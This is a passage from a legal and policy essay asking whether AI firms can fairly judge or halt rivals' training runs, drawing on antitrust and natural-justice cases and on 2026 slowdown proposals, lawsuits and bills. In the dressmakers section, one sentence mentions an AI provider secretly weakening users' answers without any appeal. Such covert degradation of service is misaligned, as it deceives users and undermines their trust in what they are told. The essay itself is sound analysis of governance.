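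The AI panel would be harder to defend than Amtrak was. Its members would be private companies, so it would face the objection to private regulators as well as the objection to self-interested ones. Members would have a conflict of interest even if they and the applicant sold to different customers, because AI firms compete for chips and electricity much as Amtrak and the freight railroads compete for track. Every training run the panel refused would leave more of both for its members.

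A refusal would also concern one developer and the facts of one project, so it would resemble the Alabama hearings more than a general rule about wages. Courts tolerate less bias in individual decisions like these than in general rules. Redish and Marshall argue that the less one believes neutral principles can settle a case, the more important the decider's independence becomes. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an unfinished model will be, so a panel member could reject a competitor's training run without visibly departing from any standard.

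Giving a public agency a role would not necessarily save the law. After the 2018 ruling, if Amtrak and the agency disagreed, no new standard took effect and the freight railroads could carry on as before. Under a licensing law that required consent from both the agency and the panel, a disagreement would prevent the run from starting. The agency could not protect the developer from the panel's refusal, and the developer would be in the same position as MOTOE. To prevent this, the agency would need the power to approve a run that the panel opposed.

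A law might instead let the panel's refusal stand unless the agency overturned it within, say, 30 days. But if the agency let most refusals through without studying them, the panel would still be making the decisions, despite the appearance of supervision. By the standard in the dental case, the agency would have to examine the reasons for each refusal and decide for itself whether they were good.

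A law would be much more likely to be upheld if the firms could only propose a size limit and submit technical assessments, while the agency made every decision. In the 1940 coal case, the Court allowed producers about that much influence. Under *Friedman*, a legislature could probably also appoint regulators who favoured pacing, since a developer that wanted to move faster has no right to a sympathetic agency. But a regulator with a financial stake in a competing firm could not rule on the developer's application.

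### Who else knows enough to decide?

The usual defence of such arrangements is that only practitioners understand the work. Alito pointed out that states had put doctors and dentists on licensing boards since before the Sherman Act existed. A board of accountants would be less likely to favour dentists over the public, he wrote, but it would know little about dentistry. (Vermeule makes a more general argument that the *nemo iudex* rule can cost too much expertise.)

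Kennedy did not dispute that professionals know things that officials don't. He praised the tradition of professional self-regulation and said that states could keep using practitioners as regulators under state supervision. He also relied on an earlier case in which doctors had argued that the threat of antitrust suits would discourage them from reviewing one another's work. The Court had replied that this was an argument for Congress. In *RTT*, the company could point to the safety of users and of the network. The European court answered that published specifications and an approval procedure would protect both without having a competitor apply them.

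In North Carolina the defence was weak on the facts, because few of the complaints that started the campaign mentioned harm to customers. It is stronger for AI. An independent laboratory can test a finished telephone against a specification, but the danger of a training run may depend on abilities that nobody has yet measured. Many of the people best able to estimate those abilities work for the firms that would sit on the panel. A supervisor who could not follow their reasoning could not review its substance, so the requirement of active supervision would be hard to meet. A state that wanted to rely on the firms' knowledge would first have to employ enough people who could tell when the firms were wrong.

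## Private bodies that ruled on rivals' products

Several AI firms could, without any statute, found a safety board, wait until customers and insurers expected its certificate, and then refuse the certificate to a rival. Engineers, dressmakers, doctors and sports federations have run private bodies with similar power. Courts have often stopped them, but seldom under the *nemo iudex* rule itself, which legally applies to few private decisions.

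### Does the rule reach a private firm?

In the United States, the constitutional right to an impartial judge applies only against the government. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process, so a person who complains of a biased private decision must first show that the state was responsible for it. This requirement, called state action, is hard to meet. In *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), a public university in Nevada had suspended its basketball coach under pressure from the NCAA, the private association that governs college sport. The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the NCAA was not a state actor, so it owed the coach no due process. A safety board founded by AI firms would probably owe no due process either, unless a government gave it legal powers, as states do with licensing boards.

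English courts care more about what a body does than about who founded it. In the 1980s the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers policed company takeovers in the City of London without statutory powers. In *Datafin* (1986), a bidder for a printing company challenged the Panel's rejection of its complaint against a rival bidder. The Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions because the Panel performed a public duty, but it found nothing wrong with this decision. A body open to such review must follow natural justice.

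Some private tribunals have the same duty even without a public function. In *Lee v Showmen's Guild* (1952), a trade association of fairground operators fined a member £100 for "unfair competition" in a quarrel over a pitch, and expelled him when he did not pay. The Court of Appeal declared the expulsion void because the association's committee had misread the association's rules. Lord Justice Denning added that such a committee must observe natural justice regardless of the members' contract. In 1974, California's supreme court imposed a similar duty of fair procedure on a society of orthodontists that had rejected an applicant.

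These constraints would probably not apply to a frontier AI firm that decided on its own to stop a competitor. The competitor has not joined any association that the firm runs, and courts are unlikely to regard sabotage or a refusal to sell as a public function. A joint safety board would be more open to legal challenge in England, particularly if the government relied on its verdicts instead of appointing a regulator.

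The rule still applies to the firm morally. Hobbes's point that the loser has no reason to accept a rival's verdict holds whether or not the rival is a public body. But a competitor that wanted a legal remedy would usually have to use competition law.

The main American provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act, covers agreements in restraint of trade. A firm that acts alone is subject to the separate law on monopolies, so cases about associations are weaker authority against it. European competition law has a similar division. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains that European law can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, including American ones. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

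### A letter about boilers

A low-water fuel cutoff stops the fuel to a boiler when the water gets too low, to keep the boiler from overheating and exploding. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s with a cutoff that had a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

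The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body with more than 90,000 members, published a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant section. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, which they worded to get the answer no.

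Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent the letter. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, the subcommittee's chairman, as they did with all such questions, so he answered a question he had helped to write. Because he treated his reply as "unofficial", he could write it without consulting the other members. A staff member signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on ASME's stationery.

The reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. But the code required only that the device cut off the fuel by the time the water reached the lowest visible part of the gauge. The appeals court pointed out that a cutoff placed high enough could meet that requirement even with a delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

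Hydrolevel learned of the reply months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but "confirmed the intent" of the first reply and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering James's part in the original question. His part became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

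The other defendants settled, and the Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable for what its volunteers had done. Justice Blackmun, writing for five of the six, reasoned that the reply hurt Hydrolevel because it had ASME's reputation behind it, and that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. If ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it could avoid liability by staying ignorant. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this harsh on a non-profit body that received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone and had gained nothing from one fraudulent answer.

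Under Blackmun's rule, an AI safety institute would have a strong reason to keep one firm's employees from writing its verdict on another firm's model. But James and Hardin had rigged the process, and Blackmun said the Court was not dealing with "a good-faith interpretation" of the code, reasonably supported by safety considerations. An honest AI firm would say that the Court left cases like its own undecided.

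### The dressmakers' tribunals

The Fashion Originators' Guild of America had a much more elaborate system for judging competitors. Its members were 176 manufacturers of women's clothes, who objected to cheaper firms copying their designs. The members called this "style piracy", although they had no patents or copyrights on the designs. They refused to supply shops that sold copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. More than half signed only because the Guild threatened to cut them off. Retailers could not easily do without the members, who in 1936 sold more than 60% of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more.

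The Guild sent "shoppers" to look for copies in stores. If a manufacturer disputed an accusation, the Guild's trial and appellate tribunals decided whether the garment was a copy. The Guild sent manufacturers red cards naming disobedient retailers, and it fined members who sold to those retailers. One fine was $1,500, according to the opinion that FindLaw reprints.

The Federal Trade Commission ordered the Guild to stop, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). IPKat's *When fashion sought to protect itself through private collective action* (2018) quotes the Court's description of the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" with "extrajudicial tribunals". The Commission had refused to hear much of the Guild's evidence that the boycott was reasonable and benefited everyone from workers to customers. The Court approved the refusal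 because the Guild aimed to destroy a rival way of doing business. Even if every state had treated copying as a legal wrong, the Guild's members could not have joined to suppress it.

The Guild's tribunals allowed appeals, whereas Anthropic offered none to the users whose answers it secretly weakened in June 2026. The appeals made no difference, because the Court objected to competitors taking over a job that belonged to legislatures and courts. American AI firms would be doing something similar if they jointly blacklisted every developer they suspected of distillation. They might have a better chance than the Guild, since distillation can involve fraud, and IPKat notes that the Court's strict approach to collective action later softened. In 1985 the Court declined to treat a buyers' cooperative's expulsion of a member without a hearing as automatically illegal. It held that fair procedure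 cannot save an otherwise illegal boycott, and that a lack of fair procedure does not by itself make an expulsion illegal. American antitrust law therefore does not enforce natural justice, although it sometimes reaches the same result.

### Packing a vote

A firm might sincerely think its competitor's product is dangerous and still break the law by arranging the decision on whether to approve it. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities copy into law. In 1980 it considered whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Nearly all conduit was then steel. Indian Head, which made the plastic conduit, said it was more pliable and cheaper to install, but there was some scientific reason to fear that it would give off toxic fumes if a high-rise building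 caught fire.

One of the Association's expert panels had approved the plastic, and only a vote at the annual meeting remained. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people and paid over $100,000 for the recruits' memberships and expenses. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting, and few had the documents they needed to follow it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

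The jury found that Allied had broken none of the Association's rules and had acted at least partly on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found Allied liable for restraining trade, partly because Allied could have expressed its opposition by less restrictive means. The jury estimated Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, an amount that antitrust law triples.

Allied argued that it was really lobbying the governments that copied the code, and so had the antitrust immunity that protects petitions to government. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan accepted that Allied hoped to influence governments, but found that it had not "confine[d] itself to efforts to persuade an independent decisionmaker", because it had organised the decision itself. Allied could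 still lobby governments with full immunity and argue its case with accurate evidence before a nonpartisan standards body, but it could not fill that body with voters who shared its financial interest. Justice White, dissenting with Justice O'Connor, thought the ruling would expose people who helped write useful safety codes to antitrust suits.

*Allied Tube* is closer than *Hydrolevel* to the case of a sincere AI firm, because the steel companies had some evidence and apparently believed some of it. Brennan wrote that an association cannot make its members' conduct lawful by adopting rules without proper safeguards, so obeying the rules of a board they had set up would not by itself protect AI firms. But the Court decided only that Allied had no immunity, and left the jury's verdict on the restraint undisturbed. Brennan also said that safety standards can help competition if they rest on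 expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result. An AI standards board could therefore listen to a frontier firm's engineers, as long as the firm did not control the vote.

### Public safety as a defence

The engineers' and steel makers' cases left some room for a firm that could prove the danger was real. The U.S. Supreme Court had left much less room in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics prohibited its 69,000 members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that low bids would tempt engineers to do inferior work and people could die in badly designed buildings.

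The trial court did not investigate whether price competition had ever had this effect, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Under the "rule of reason", the test for agreements that are not illegal on their face, a judge considers whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition. Whether competition is good for the public is a question for Congress, which has exempted some industries. Justice Stevens called the Society's safety argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He wrote that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if they are badly made, and that an exception for dangerous products would therefore amount to repealing the Act.

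Stevens left individuals free to act on the same worry. A customer may choose an engineer by reputation, and an engineer may decline to quote a price until the job is clear. Likewise, an AI firm could stop its own training run for safety reasons without violating the Sherman Act. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was unlawful because it was far too broad, but he left open whether a profession might justify a restriction on grounds other than increased competition.

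A federal appeals court tried to give doctors such a justification. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Committee on Quackery to get rid of chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine. The AMA's ethical code forbade doctors to associate with "unscientific practitioners", and in 1966 its governing body labelled chiropractic an unscientific cult. Doctors could then neither refer patients to chiropractors nor accept referrals from them. Four chiropractors sued in 1976 and lost before a jury. The appeals court ordered a new trial in 1983, and said that if the chiropractors showed that the boycott restricted competition, the AMA could still defend it by proving four things:

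1. It genuinely cared about scientific method in treating patients.
2. That concern was objectively reasonable.
3. The concern was its main motive for the boycott.
4. It could not have satisfied the concern in a way that restricted competition less.

The second trial ended in 1987 with a judgment against the AMA, which the Seventh Circuit upheld in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990). The trial judge accepted, with some doubt, that the AMA's concern was genuine, and that it was the main motive. The AMA failed on the other two points. Its Committee on Quackery had plenty of material suggesting that all chiropractic was unscientific, but also had evidence that chiropractors treated some problems, such as back injuries, better than doctors did. The committee's members were not open-minded about that evidence. The AMA also offered no proof that a milder measure, such as educating the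 public, would have failed. The courts did not decide whether chiropractic works.

*Wilk* is the nearest thing to a precedent for a firm with a sincere safety motive, but it would help such a firm less than it seems to. The appeals court doubted whether the defence had survived later Supreme Court decisions, but did not have to decide. The defence also concerned a doctor's care for that doctor's own patients, and the court had told the trial judge to keep the jury from considering a "generalized public interest motive". An AI firm that wanted to stop a rival to protect the world would have that kind of motive. Its argument would be slightly better if it refused to connect its own customers to a system it considered dangerous.

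Still, the four questions are sensible ones to ask an AI firm. Two of them concern sincerity, which a firm like Anthropic might well establish. The AMA lost on the other two, which concern the evidence and the alternatives. Its committee also suggests how a biased decider goes wrong in practice. The members had evidence favourable to chiropractic, but they had already made up their minds about it.

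### Skating and football

European judges have come closer to applying the *nemo iudex* rule to private bodies. On 21 December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in two cases about sports federations that ran competitions and also decided whether others could run competitions of their own.

The International Skating Union organises the main speed-skating championships. Its rules allowed it to ban for life any skater who raced in an event it had not authorised. In 2014 a South Korean company planned to hold races in Dubai, and two Dutch skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, complained to the European Commission that the threat of a ban kept skaters from taking part. The Commission found that the rules broke competition law, and the Court agreed. The Court also objected that skaters could challenge a ban only before the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland, and that no court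 of an EU country could check whether the arbitrators had respected EU competition law.

The football case began with the European Super League, which twelve leading clubs announced in April 2021 as a rival to the Champions League. FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football federations, had warned that clubs and players who joined such a league could lose their places in official competitions. Most of the clubs withdrew within days. The company behind the league sued in Madrid, and the court there asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

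The Court accepted that a sport may need common rules, and that a federation may require new competitions to get its approval. But a dominant body that can keep potential competitors out of its market has an obvious conflict of interest. It must therefore use criteria that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and precise enough for a court to review, and its penalties must be proportionate. FIFA and UEFA had no rules ensuring this, so their power of approval was itself an abuse, though the Court did not say that they had to approve the Super League.

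In its 2008 ruling on Greek motorcycle races, the Court objected to a power that came from the state. In the football case it held that limits are even more necessary if a dominant body gives itself such a power by its own conduct. That reasoning could cover an AI safety board whose founders also sold AI models, if customers in the EU would not buy a model without the board's approval. The judges do not seem to have required the federations to give up either role, so the ruling is more lenient than a strict *nemo iudex* rule, under which a judge with shares in a canal company cannot hear the company's case even if the judge publishes precise criteria for deciding it.

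An AI board would struggle to write such criteria without an agreed measure of danger. If it could say only that a training run seemed too dangerous, it would be using the open-ended discretion that the Court objected to. It could publish a test that every model had to pass, but it would then have to apply the same test to its founders' models.

### When the danger could be catastrophic

A firm that feared a catastrophe could fairly object that all these cases involved smaller dangers. A bad cutoff might blow up one boiler, and plastic conduit might poison the people in one building. Courts could also refuse to hear competitors' safety arguments without leaving the public unprotected, because states and cities had their own building laws and all 50 states licensed chiropractors. The Fire Protection Association was able to correct its mistake by approving plastic conduit for buildings of fewer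 than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. But nobody could undo a disaster caused by a training run, and the firm might find that no regulator had the power to stop the run in time.

Wrongful exclusion can be hard to reverse. Hydrolevel had sold its business before it won its case, and an AI developer that lost a year of training might not recover either. But that loss is much smaller than a catastrophe, and part of the Supreme Court's reasoning is weaker when the danger is greater. Justice Stevens feared that an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the Sherman Act, because so many products are dangerous. An exception for products that could kill millions would cover very few, provided that someone other than a competitor decided which ones.

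However, a greater danger does not make a competitor's judgment more accurate, and it makes an accusation more commercially useful. McDonnell & Miller could take customers from Hydrolevel with one unofficial letter because people are afraid of exploding boilers. People would presumably be more afraid of an AI system that a leading laboratory had called a threat to civilisation.

The worse the possible catastrophe, the more false alarms are justified to avoid missing a dangerous project. This can make a biased judge preferable to a neutral one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 1,000 projects are dangerous. A neutral reviewer stops 8 of them, along with 50 safe projects. A competitor, who gains from every halt, stops 9 of the dangerous projects and 400 safe ones. The competitor catches one more dangerous project but wrongly halts 350 more safe ones. That is the better result if missing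 a dangerous project is more than 350 times as bad as halting a safe one, and a catastrophe might easily be that bad.

The same reasoning can also justify stopping all 1,000 projects, including the competitor's own. That would catch the last dangerous project but wrongly halt another 590, so it is better than leaving the decision to the competitor if missing a danger is more than 590 times as bad as a wrongful halt. A neutral reviewer who knew how bad a missed danger would be could also become more cautious, but that knowledge would give the reviewer no reason to suspect some firms more than others.

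So the scale of the catastrophe affects how cautious a decider should be, but is not in itself a reason to let a competitor decide. The competitor would need a further advantage, such as better information or the ability to act before anyone else could. Better information is a weak reason, because the competitor can usually share it, as Brennan told the steel makers to do. Speed is a stronger reason if no public body can act in time. A firm might then be able to show, as *Wilk* required, that no milder measure would have worked, which the AMA never tried to show. An AI firm would at least have to publish its evidence and ask the government to act before it could claim that those measures had failed.

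## AI firms agreeing to slow down together

An AI firm that is not entitled to stop a rival by itself could try to persuade its rivals to slow down with it. Dario Amodei proposed this in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Competitors are unlikely to accept a slowdown that mainly benefits one of them, so a joint decision is less biased than one firm's in that important respect. The firms may well still agree to a slowdown that benefits them all at other people's expense.

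### The September proposal

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with much the same access as employees.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to make the other companies do the same. The rest of the plan needs others' consent. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

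Coordination among the companies could break competition law. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the discussions "or at least" enabled them, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. He thought officials did not have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements and said OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

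The signatories of the July statement included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, in case the world needed one, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance, which could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In September, Amodei was instead asking the government to let the companies work out limits among themselves.

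### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They say that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

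The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' favourable replies as acceptance. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had by then spent some weeks working together. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

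The argument about the waiver seems weak. A careful company asks for permission when the law is unclear, and companies would stop asking if courts treated a request as an admission of guilt. The plaintiffs must also prove an agreement, since section 1 does not prohibit competitors from independently making the same choice. An executive who praises a proposal has not necessarily promised to act on it. The weeks of joint work could matter more than the public praise, depending on what the companies discussed.

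The plaintiffs do not say that the safety concerns are fake, and they probably don't need to, because the Supreme Court told the engineers' society in 1978 that concern for public safety does not excuse an agreement to restrict competition. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said that AI "could kill us all" if its safety depended on "private self-serving agreements" between for-profit companies. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down for safety reasons. They also do not object when companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to competitors deciding the matter among themselves, which is close to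 a *nemo iudex* objection made under antitrust law. The four companies did not immediately comment on the suit.

### When competitors check one another

In the invented example used earlier, a general halt harms the world by 100 and might avert a harm of 10,000. An impartial decider would halt if the chance of averting that harm was above 1%, the leading firm if it was above 0.9%, and a follower if it was above 1.3%. If every firm has to agree, they slow down only when the chance is above 1.3%. The leader's self-interest then no longer affects the result, and the group will, if anything, slow down too late.

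This protection disappears if all the firms gain from a slowdown. Suppose a slowdown costs each of four firms 30 in delayed sales but saves each 50, because a firm can buy fewer chips when the other three aren't racing ahead. Each firm then gains 20 and agrees to the slowdown above 0.8%, so requiring unanimity makes no difference. Together the firms gain 80, but the world as a whole loses 100, so everyone else loses 180.

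The bias is greater if the firms bargain as a group and each counts the combined gain of 80. They would then slow down whenever the probability of harm was above 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for the firm in the earlier example that gained 40 from halting one rival. A group of competitors can therefore be more biased than a single firm, although it is uncertain whether real AI firms would save money by slowing down.

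Competitors can also correct one another's estimates of the danger. If Anthropic exaggerated the risk of a Google project, Google's engineers could explain the mistake and would have every reason to. But discussion would not remove a mistake that all the firms have an interest in making. The four companies in the lawsuit all sell access to models that users cannot download, and compete with developers who give their models away. If each of them tripled its estimate of the danger from open models, their average would also be three times too high. The dressmakers' guild had the same weakness, because its members competed with one another but all gained from keeping copies out of the shops.

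### A bill that would let firms agree to delay

Congress already had a bill that would grant something like Amodei's waiver, and in some ways more. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in July. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as the theft of a model by a hostile state, help with biological weapons, or a loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk.

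Under this bill, the companies would decide whether to halt. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need the department's approval. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had any other purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their agreement would probably increase AI risks overall.

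The burden of proof is a safeguard, but it requires a court to investigate the companies' motives, which the *nemo iudex* rule was designed to avoid. A judge might treat a large commercial gain as evidence of another purpose, but a company with sincere fears could pass the test however much it gained. Once the companies had proved their purpose, the Attorney General could object only that the delay made AI more dangerous, so nobody would have to consider whether a small reduction in risk justified a large loss to customers.

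The bill also does not limit the companies to restricting their own AI. Two firms that rent out computing power could agree to refuse it to a third firm whose training run they considered dangerous, and argue that they were limiting the development of AI to reduce a covered risk. The bill's clause against boycotts mentions only the exemption for sharing information. The omission may be a drafting mistake. A one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal, and a court might read the exemption for limiting development narrowly for that reason. Congress could remove the doubt by restricting that exemption to AI that the parties develop or sell.

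A firm excluded by two companies' agreement might not find out about it, because the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices from the public. The department could use the notices only to seek an injunction. The excluded firm could still sue over any violation that the bill did not exempt, but it would first have to suspect that the agreement existed.

The bill would provide little more than the possibility of official review, which the Supreme Court thought inadequate in the dental board's case. Congress may accept less than the Court required, but an exemption that made an agreement lawful would not make the companies impartial.

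The summary presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese firms that copy American models. It lists sharing information and assistance among the things companies could do, but not agreements to delay. Google is among the bill's supporters. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill before Amodei's essay made the subject prominent.

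### The White House accord and the draft bills

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord has no legal force, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so each company would still decide whether to halt its own work. This keeps competitors from using the accord against one another, but it also leaves every company judging its own conduct, usually with a commercial interest in carrying on. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the terms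 binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would give the decision to the government. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would let officials block dangerous models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Under one proposal the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

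In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had written and shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement explaining the draft from Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said officials had wanted to see what Anthropic's published policy ideas would look like as legislation. The draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay were too new to put into legal language.

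Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model. The Commerce Department would ask the court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, and would support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Critics thought the draft required the department to prove too much. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

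Mowshowitz would rather have the government take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He points out that officials in effect did this to Fable 5 in June, without a formal way to challenge them. His proposal can be consistent with natural justice if the developer gets a prompt hearing before a judge, though the developer could lose a lot of money while it waited.

His further objection matters more for bias. The company under investigation would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. It could then avoid a halt by picking a lenient one. Rivals would have no such influence over the case. Anthropic's draft is therefore among the better protected of that autumn's proposals against a competitor's self-interest, but its weakness is the self-interest of the company that might have to stop.

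### Whether the firms' request is self-serving

Karpf thinks the details of these plans matter less than who makes them. He believes that Amodei wants the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself, and that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the Commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". They do not oppose safety talks themselves, and discuss how to structure them until Washington provides better leadership.

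Altman's reply gives the word "ruse" some support. If OpenAI could begin the work without an exemption, the industry may need one less than Amodei suggested. But the companies did not invent the legal risk, whatever else they hoped to gain from a waiver. Felstead had raised it before Amodei's September essay. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter companies from testing models together and sharing information, even when this would clearly help. In June 2026, Felstead argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay.

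The best reply to Karpf is that companies would be slowing themselves down, which costs them money, whereas the College of Physicians never proposed to fine its own members for practising. That reply is fair when a company acts alone. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before its competitors had to, and in November it delayed its own training. The reply is weaker for a joint slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that no company would fall behind another and that the United States would keep its lead. The companies would still have to wait for some of their revenue, but their restraint is much weaker evidence of sincerity if an agreement removes most of its cost.

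A defender of the plan could also point to government involvement, but that would move the decision away from the companies only if a public body examined the proposed limit, heard from people who opposed it, and could refuse it. A mediator only helps the companies reach their own agreement, and an official who grants a waiver only permits one. Neither has to decide whether the slowdown is justified.

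Amodei's second essay partly moves towards this. In September he described coordination as something frontier companies would do, with government support where the law required it. In November he restated it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. If Congress passed such limits and a public agency enforced them, Karpf could no longer say that the industry was regulating itself, though he could still complain that Anthropic had shaped the rules.

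### The people who are not in the room

The companies whose leaders endorsed the September plan are large American developers with models near the frontier. Their subscribers had no say in it, and neither did developers of open models or startups that might have challenged these companies in a year or two. Four subscribers went to court, partly because they had no say.

A slowdown would not hurt all of these people in the same way. A limit on the most capable models might help a startup by holding the leaders back while it caught up. But it could suffer if the agreement also required expensive tests and audits that the leaders already had the staff to carry out. The Washington Examiner compares this to makers of new medicines designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could get through it.

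Open models are a harder case. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw dangerous models would exclude all open models. There is a serious safety argument for such a rule, but it would also benefit companies that charge for access to their models and lose business to free ones. Open-model developers might have a good answer, such as that a particular model is too weak to be dangerous or that publishing it lets outsiders find faults, but nobody in the September discussions had an interest in giving that answer for them. A private agreement among competitors doesn't give these developers a hearing or an impartial judge.

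Chinese developers are also absent. Amodei sensibly leaves them to negotiations between governments, but an agreement among American companies could affect them sooner. The Banks-Schiff bill counts AI development by China and certain other countries as a covered risk if it seriously threatens national security. American firms could cite that risk when agreeing to restrict access to their own models.

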